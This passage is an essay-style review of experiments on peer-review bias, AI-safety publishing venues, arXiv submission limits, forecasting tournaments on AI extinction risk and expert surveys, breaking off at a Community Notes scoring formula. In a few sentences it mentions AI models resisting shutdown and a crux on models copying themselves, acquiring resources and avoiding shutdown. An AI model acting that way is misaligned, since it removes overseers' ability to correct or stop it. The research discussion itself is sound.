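Conferences are a main way to publish in computer science, and they differ on whether reviewers may see who wrote a paper. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two policies at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two pools. Nearly all of the 500 papers each had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not.

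Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers with prestigious authors. The last column shows what each multiplier would do to a paper that otherwise had a 25% chance of a positive review:

| Prestige of the authors | Share of papers | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 18% | 2.10 | 41% |
| Famous author | 16% | 1.63 | 35% |
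| Top-50 university | 27% | 1.58 | 34% |

Authors counted as famous if they had at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 papers overall. Papers with a female author had a multiplier of 0.78. That could be chance in this experiment, but it fits the small disadvantage found when the results of several experiments are combined.

The multipliers may be too high. To separate the effect of a name from the quality of the paper, Tomkins and colleagues measured quality by the average score from the two reviewers who saw no names. Those two reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38, so nearly half the variation in the average reflects who happened to review the paper. If famous authors write better papers than such a rough measure can show, reviewers who saw the names could look biased when they were only recognising good work. Reviewers who saw names also bid to review fewer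 papers, about 20 on average against 25 for the others, and slightly favoured papers from top companies and universities. The experiment ended before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it doesn't show how names affected final decisions.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, removed differences in quality by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations and Inoua's had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, which nobody could find online. The manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. These are the results for the 313 reviewers whose invitation didn't name an author:

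| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six questions the journal asked, including whether its information was new and whether the data supported its conclusions. A reviewer who can't check every step has some reason to trust an experienced author, but who wrote the paper doesn't affect whether its information is new.

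The novice's disadvantage may be smaller in ordinary reviewing, where people often know the author's name before they agree to review. When the invitation named Inoua, those who accepted were more lenient, and their recommendations did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name, but Smith still had an advantage. Among people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it gave no name.

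Both the paper and the contrast between its authors were unusual. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate abstracts that varied in the author's country and university, and found little bias. A person's reputation may matter more than an employer's. Scientists may also behave differently in a survey than when they review a paper for a journal. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the evidence, says such biases are highly sensitive to context but that small ones can accumulate into large disparities.

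Names probably affect forum votes on AI risk too. The reviewers in Huber and colleagues' study had a full manuscript to judge, and their verdicts still differed greatly depending on which author was named. Someone who spends a minute deciding whether to upvote a long post has less to go on besides the name.

### The same methods with opposite results

A critic of the majority view has a more direct worry, that reviewers will judge the work more harshly because they dislike its conclusion. Mahoney (1977) tested this in *Publication Prejudices* on 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal. Behaviourists often used rewards to change behaviour, such as prizes for children's schoolwork. Some psychologists argued that this made children lose interest once the prizes stopped, but behaviourists almost uniformly denied it.

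Mahoney wrote up a fictitious experiment in which some children won toys for solving puzzles. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. In one version, the results supported the behaviourists. In another, Mahoney swapped the data and labels for two groups of children, so that equally clear results contradicted them. Reviewers rated the paper from 0 to 6:

| | Results supported reviewers' view | Results contradicted it |
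|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Noticed a mistake in the methods | 25% | 71% |

The mistake was an accident. The manuscript described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and Mahoney had overlooked it.

Mahoney's design is the cleanest for detecting suppressed dissent because both versions of the manuscript had the same question, the same procedure and equally clear results. Comparisons of karma can't rule out a difference in quality between the two sides.

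Reviewers could argue that surprising results deserve closer checking because they are more likely to come from errors. But that doesn't excuse the reviewers who liked the results, three-quarters of whom missed the mistake. If reviewers check only unwelcome findings closely, errors that favour the majority will accumulate in published work.

Only 67 reviewers replied, and the percentages in the last row correspond to 3 of 12 people and 10 of 14, a difference that barely reaches statistical significance. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' opinions from the journal they worked for. Dislike of dissent can't explain why two further groups, who saw ambiguous results, gave the lowest recommendations of all, whichever side the discussion section took. Reviewers who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, about the same as those who saw welcome ones. One remedy would therefore be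 to have reviewers judge the question and methods before they see the findings.

The textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?* describes Mahoney's work as largely forgotten. Later experiments have tested for a related bias in favour of positive findings. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises one in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read about a medical trial that had found either a positive result or no difference. Those who read the positive version were more likely to recommend it, gave its methods higher marks and found fewer errors. The pattern matches Mahoney's in a larger sample, but a trial that finds no difference doesn't necessarily contradict what its reviewers believe. According to Discover, earlier experiments of this type generally found larger effects than a more recent one that used dummy submissions and an analysis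 plan published in advance. The bias probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

Someone could adapt Mahoney's design to AI risk by writing up a fictitious test of whether AI models resist being shut down. Half the reviewers would read that the models resisted and half that they didn't, with the same methods in both versions. Sending both versions to sceptics and to people worried about AI would show whether one camp is harsher than the other on unwelcome results. The design works only for experiments, though, because nobody can reverse the conclusion of a theoretical argument, such as one that machines will escape human control, without changing the reasoning.

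### When reviewers talk to each other

At most leading machine learning conferences, reviewers discuss each paper in a private online thread after submitting their reviews. Each thread resembles a small expert forum, and researchers have run randomized experiments on them.

In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first person to speak sways the rest. They chose 1,544 papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers. For about half, chosen at random, they asked the reviewer who had given the highest score to open the discussion, and for the rest, the reviewer who had given the lowest. They then asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in, so that similar people took part in both groups. Not everyone complied,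 but the initial scores of those who opened discussions averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The conference accepted 21% of papers in the group where a favourable reviewer opened the discussion and 25% in the other. Herding would have produced a gap in the opposite direction, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so favourable openers are unlikely to have raised acceptance by more than about a point. Some of the papers were less borderline than they had looked, which would have made an effect harder to detect. But the scores showed no sign of herding either, since reviewers moved towards the paper's average score whoever spoke first.

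One likely reason is that reviewers had already committed to an opinion in writing. They could also read one another's reviews, so the opening comment may have told them little new. In peer review, every reviewer makes a first judgement privately, which is Banerjee's remedy for herding. A forum that shows scores from the second reader onwards lacks this protection.

Other signals, such as a fellow reviewer's seniority, may still influence reviewers. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested whether senior reviewers have more influence when reviewers can see each other's names. At the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, they randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions that either showed or hid the reviewers' names. They counted professors and professional researchers as senior, and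 students and postdocs as junior.

| Initial score closest to the final decision | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A senior reviewer's | 50% | 40% |
| A junior reviewer's | 25% | 29% |
| Tie between senior and junior | 25% | 31% |

The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The discussions with names also happened to have more senior reviewers (181 of 289, compared with 169 of 289), which may explain part of it. Junior reviewers posted equally often in both conditions, so they didn't seem to keep quiet when others could see their names. Senior reviewers posted more when their names were hidden. The experiment can't show whether senior reviewers' extra influence made decisions worse, because their judgement may have been better.

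The discussions without names were just as polite. In a survey, about 7% of reviewers said they had experienced dishonest behaviour at this or another venue because reviewers could see each other's identities. These results make a reasonable case for hiding names, even if the effect on seniority is smaller than it looks.

Rastogi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Misha Teplitskiy and others, who showed reviewers scores from fictitious colleagues. Reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered high scores in 64% of cases but raised low ones in only 24%. Reviewers may not follow the first speaker in a discussion but still be swayed by other people's scores. If the same asymmetry holds elsewhere, it could be especially bad for an unusual paper with one enthusiastic reviewer and two doubtful ones, because the enthusiast is more likely to change their score.

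Agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the group is right. In three experiments on grant applications, separate panels agreed with each other less after discussion than individual reviewers had beforehand. Each panel reached a consensus, but the panels often reached different ones, much as the eight groups of music listeners produced different hits.

### How much of a decision is chance

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, assigned 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees and accepted a paper if either committee wanted it (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Arbitrariness of peer review* (2015) analyses the 166 papers that both committees reviewed. The acceptance rate was 22.5%, and 60% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, compared with 77.5% if papers had been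 accepted at random at the same rate.

Those percentages imply roughly these numbers of papers:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 15 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 107 |

If the committees had chosen at random, they would have agreed on accepting about 8 papers instead of 15. So they shared some judgement of quality, but most of the accepted papers got in partly by luck. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, when the conference was much larger (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with about 26% in 2014, and about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had run the process again.

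This much chance makes it easy to mistake bad luck for prejudice. In a famous experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published psychology papers from prestigious departments and resubmitted them to the same journals under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. Of the other nine, the journals rejected eight, often for serious flaws in the methods. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, and at that rate, nine papers would get at least eight rejections 44% of the time by chance. Peters and Ceci also did not resubmit any papers under prestigious names, so the experiment can't separate the effect of prestige from inconsistent reviewing, though many people cite it as evidence of bias towards prestigious authors.

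If people voted independently, scores on popular forum posts could be much more consistent than conference decisions, because many more people judge each post. If readers agreed with each other as much as the reviewers in Tomkins and colleagues' experiment did, with a correlation of 0.38, the average score from three readers would correlate at about 0.65 with the average from another three. With 30 readers in each group, the correlation would be about 0.95, though the scores could still be wrong.

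A second conference committee might have reached a different decision on a paper criticizing mainstream views on AI risk, so one rejection is weak evidence of hostility, and one acceptance is equally weak evidence that experts in general find the argument convincing.

### Forums or journals for AI safety

Much of the early literature on AI risk appeared on forums and personal websites, without formal review. The Alignment Forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but they thought an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

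Speed is the simplest argument for forums. An author can post an idea in the morning and have objections by the evening, while a conference takes months to reach a decision that another committee might have reversed. Forums are also more open to unusual ideas. When few computer scientists took the danger from superintelligent machines seriously, Mahoney's results suggest that reviewers might have judged papers about it more harshly because they disagreed with them.

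People who want more formal review accept much of this. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, argues in a post about its planned features that traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. It also argues that machine learning conferences give too much weight to short-term gains in capability, and that their reviewers are rushed and have little motivation. In its view, workshops accept some good alignment research but filter it poorly, and publishing there does little for a career.

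The journal's main criticism of forums is that a few posts attract deep scrutiny while less popular ones often get no thorough expert review. Votes therefore influence which arguments people check, as well as which ones they see. A journal editor can assign reviewers to a paper that nobody would have upvoted, so an unpopular argument may get a careful reading before it is rejected.

Forums can also be insular. Their readers may share an assumption that an economist or neuroscientist would question. Outside experts have little reason to spend a week checking a forum post, since universities give them no credit for it. Work without formal review also carries less weight with outsiders. Wikipedia's rules on sources, for example, give it less weight, and the journal reports that people who explain AI risks to the public prefer peer-reviewed research.

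Review by outsiders, like experts' votes, would help more with technical claims than with the question of whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Authors can also post early to collect objections, then submit a corrected version for review.

*The Alignment Journal* opened for submissions in October 2026, according to its announcement (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). Its senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London as well as researchers from alignment organisations. It plans to pay most reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper. For each accepted paper, a reviewer also writes a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, so that readers learn more than that the paper was accepted. The organisers had tried both ideas with lower pay, up to $500 per reviewer, for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference.

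The experiments on names suggest some weaknesses in the journal's design. According to its organisation and scope announcement, the journal requires authors to post a public version of their paper under their own names, so reviewers can easily find out who wrote it. Reviewers stay anonymous during the review, but the journal plans to publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. A reviewer who supports a strange paper would therefore be publicly associated with it if it is accepted, while one who blocks it would stay anonymous. The organisers acknowledge that a reviewer could unfairly get a good paper rejected without being identified.

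The journal welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work, so a critic who finds a flaw in a proposed method for controlling AI should be able to submit it there. But editors decline position essays before review if they lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and are unlikely to consider papers on governance or social effects. Many broad arguments for or against the view that AI will cause a catastrophe would still have to appear elsewhere.

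### A limit that ignores approval

Such essays may now be harder to post on arXiv, a free repository where researchers share papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable but don't review them in depth. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began to require that review articles and position papers come with proof of acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference, Singh (2025) reports. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, but moderators had let some through. An essay arguing that AI will stay under human control could count as a position paper, in which case its author would need reviewers' approval before posting it there.

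Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited everyone, in every field, to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a stopgap. The site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 requests for support. AI tools help people write papers much faster, but the number of volunteers who check the papers has not kept up.

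This cap gives popular and unpopular arXiv authors the same two submissions, while LessWrong's limits depend on how readers voted on a user's recent writing. On arXiv, a small double standard among readers therefore can't grow into a large difference in how often people may publish.

The cap restricts good work as much as bad. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to moderators' time instead of to how much research people are doing. She also points out that moderators' judgements still affect how much someone can post, because rejected submissions count towards the limit. An author whose first two papers of the month are rejected can't submit a third until the next month.

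The cap can also favor large collaborations, even though it is the same for everyone. It applies only to the submitter, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Five people who write everything together could post ten papers a month, while a critic working alone could post two.

A flat cap also suits papers better than comments. Most researchers finish fewer than two papers a month, so the limit rarely affects them. On a forum, a cap low enough to stop someone flooding a thread might also stop an author answering ten critics in an afternoon. To avoid this, LessWrong could apply the same daily cap to everyone but exempt replies under a user's own posts, as it already does for most of its limits. That would protect unpopular users from the effects of downvotes, but it would also make popular users write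 less, which LessWrong's voters might not want.

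## Structured argument about extinction risk in forecasting tournaments

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and skilled forecasters argue for months about human extinction. Participants had no karma to lose and could earn money for being accurate or for explaining themselves well. If voting is what keeps sceptics and worried people apart on forums, the two sides should have moved closer together here.

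### Four rounds of forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions about matters such as foreign elections and the price of gold. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or extinction risk in general. About 30 of these experts specialised in AI.

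Everyone estimated the chance that AI and other dangers would cause extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered shorter-term questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest AI experiment. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the procedure in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

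1. Participants made their first forecasts privately, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of people like themselves, so that superforecasters worked with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers combined these teams. Superforecasters and experts now had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

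Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all. The first round was private, which is Banerjee's remedy for information cascades. The EA Forum's debate weeks have no such round.

For the short-term questions, the organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best expected score if they state what they believe. Under one common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks an event is 20% likely and reports 20% expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she says 5% to sound level-headed, her expected penalty rises to 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.18.

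A bonus due in 2100 would not motivate people to work harder today, so on the long-term questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Participants also gave their own estimates. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had found in *Reciprocal Scoring* that people rewarded in this way were as accurate on checkable questions as people rewarded for predicting the events themselves. However, if the superforecasters or experts are wrong, the method rewards participants for predicting their mistake. The organisers mainly report participants' own long-term estimates, for which they received no reward.

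Participants also voted on which of their teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes rather than karma. In the second stage, all of a participant's teammates came from the same group, so any prize votes then would have rewarded explanations that appealed to that group.

### A gap that stayed open

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates from the end of the tournament:

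| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In the first round, the median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The gap later narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Both medians fell, so the gap narrowed only because the experts' fell further.

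Karger doesn't put much weight on even this convergence, partly because news during those months could have reassured the experts. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, which could also have moved the median. Suppose five experts estimate the risk at 1%, 3%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls from 6% to 3% although nobody has changed their mind.

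Karger read many of the discussions as they happened. Some were excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one kind of exchange, an expert cited the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and they made no further progress. Karger thinks the format may have been partly to blame, because people typed comments on a website and nobody guided them towards the source of their disagreement.

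Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when the outcome is so far off that they are unlikely to be embarrassed by it. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Spending a lot of time among like-minded people could cause that overestimate, and a forum that promotes popular opinions might make it worse, but the tournament didn't test this.

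The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median estimate for 2100 was 0.24%, though that group contained only five people. This pattern doesn't establish that the best judges are sceptics, because a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the consensus among superforecasters. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

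The estimates may also depend on which numbers people see. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers then showed them the probabilities of some rare events, and the median dropped to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the researchers later removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. The researchers had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are probably harder to sway. Still, the size of the change is a reason not to read too much into the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

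### Eight weeks on AI alone

Critics of the tournament said participants had covered too many dangers to engage properly with any of them. In April and May 2023, the institute therefore asked 22 people to argue only about AI, a project that Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given very low estimates in the tournament. The 11 worried participants were experts recommended by other effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

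For eight weeks, sceptics and worried participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried participants 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the changes in their forecasts had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

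These numbers were too far apart for even a good argument to close the gap. To move from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence about 333 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. An argument that doubled the odds would move the sceptic only to 0.2%.

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their estimates) that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought the finding was only about 1% likely. If their numbers are consistent, the opposite answer would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, so they expected the answer to change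 their estimate very little.

The worried group would learn more from a negative answer, because it would mean that AI had advanced for years without showing these abilities. Even so, resolving one of the top cruxes would on average close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. Several cruxes might narrow the gap further if their answers all pointed the same way, but the researchers asked about each one separately. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react.

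Some popular subjects of debate, including AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many of its abilities, turned out to be weak cruxes. A much stronger crux for both groups was whether their own peers would become more or less worried. Paying attention when well-informed colleagues change their minds is sensible, but if everyone waits for their colleagues to move, a group can hold an opinion for longer than its members' own evidence justifies.

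The two sides agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe outcomes included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, so these similar estimates don't show that the two sides agreed about extinction.

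The two groups disagreed most about timing and how society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but hold back from using it widely, because of coordination or prohibitive costs. The worried group gave this a 4% chance.

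The two groups' forecasts reflected different ideas about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent animals. In the comments on the results, one reader argued that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because past experience supports the other side. Another replied that their predictions deserve suspicion for that very reason, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

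Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, which is evidence against a simple misunderstanding as the cause of their disagreement. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's own version, that humanity will survive only if many things go right and that some of them seem unlikely. The two sides may have understood each other less well than the researchers thought.

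### What votes can and can't explain

Both projects removed karma, and most of the original disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts remained at the end. The two groups had already disagreed in their first private forecasts, so voting can't be the main cause of the gap.

Removing votes in 2022 did not undo any influence they had already had on participants' opinions, though. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the experts had probably read the forums for years. Karma may have helped form their opinions even if it wasn't needed to maintain them.

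Votes may matter more to newcomers, by influencing which side's arguments they read first. If people with settled views rarely change them, even after 80 hours of discussion, then what they read before they formed those views could have a lasting effect. Neither project tested this, because both chose people who already had experience or firm opinions.

The institute's methods may also have made people more stubborn. Tournament participants got to know their own side before they met the other, and one of them suspected that team loyalty had contributed to the deadlock. In the follow-up, the organisers chose people for the side they were on, so someone who changed their mind might have felt they were letting their side down.

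This objection could explain why the gap didn't close, but not why it existed, since it was wider before the teams formed. A fair test would put some participants in mixed teams from the start, without telling anyone which participants were experts and which were superforecasters. Rastogi and colleagues did something similar when they hid reviewers' names from each other. If the anonymous teams converged and the others didn't, group identity would explain much of the failure to converge.

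### Experts who don't live on the forums

A survey of people who build and study AI offers a comparison with opinion on the forums. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% (about ten people) were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

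Many of these experts didn't know ideas that LessWrong's regular readers take for granted. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. It is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract overstates how unfamiliar the experts were with instrumental convergence. It says only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it.

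Field asked how far people agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

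If most voters on a forum think like the safety researchers in the first column, its consensus will look much firmer than opinion in the field as a whole. The consensus may still be right, since safety researchers have thought more about the question, but people also choose to work on safety because they are already worried.

Field divides the experts into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, based on answers that tended to go together. For instance, people who thought the risks were overstated were also more likely to think AI would have no goals of its own. Two camps could produce this pattern, but so could a single range of opinion with many people in the middle. Among the experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a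 fifth must have agreed with both statements, and these experts don't clearly belong to either camp.

People who knew less about safety research were also less worried, so Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Causation could also run the other way, if worry leads people to read more about safety.

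Field tested whether reading changes opinions by giving participants one of four short texts at random. One was a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and another was a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so Field would have missed a modest effect. The texts also took only about five minutes to read, which makes them a poor test of how years on a forum affect opinions.

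Public debate shows a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks lasting control of superintelligent AI is impossible, agree that extinction would be unacceptable but disagree about, for example, how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. In principle, evidence could settle these disagreements, but some of it may arrive too late.

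### Forecasts against events

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so by more:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
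| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and carbon capture, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. The median climate expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

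Individual participants also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, as one would expect from Condorcet's theorem when people's errors are partly independent.

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too cautious. When he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype, but his figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 turned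 out to be too low.

Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for the 2025 score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also close on most of the other tests, although it was 20 points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skills. People who answer surveys about AI benchmarks probably follow the subject more closely than most superforecasters do.

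Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved in nine months, although the panelists were not paid to persuade each other.

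On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AI that can outperform leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work is 2047, and the experts' is 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace. In a survey in April and May 2026, they predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR announced that a model had reached three hours and six minutes.

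Events seem to have brought the groups closer together than arguments did, but only on how fast and how far AI will change the world. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with estimates of extinction risk. Being surprised by fast progress doesn't make people pessimistic either. In the 2026 survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

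A survey after the tournament separated the question of AI progress from the question of extinction more directly. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. The experts therefore still thought extinction six times as likely as the superforecasters did under the same assumption. A forum member who correctly predicted the speed of AI progress has earned some trust on that subject, but their karma may give them just as much influence when they write about extinction.

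## Community Notes and ranking by agreement across camps

Superforecasters and AI experts argued for months without agreeing on the risk of extinction, but a site can still find comments that both sides of such a dispute consider useful. X (formerly Twitter) tries to do this with Community Notes. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

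### How the score works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the method while the feature still had that name. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

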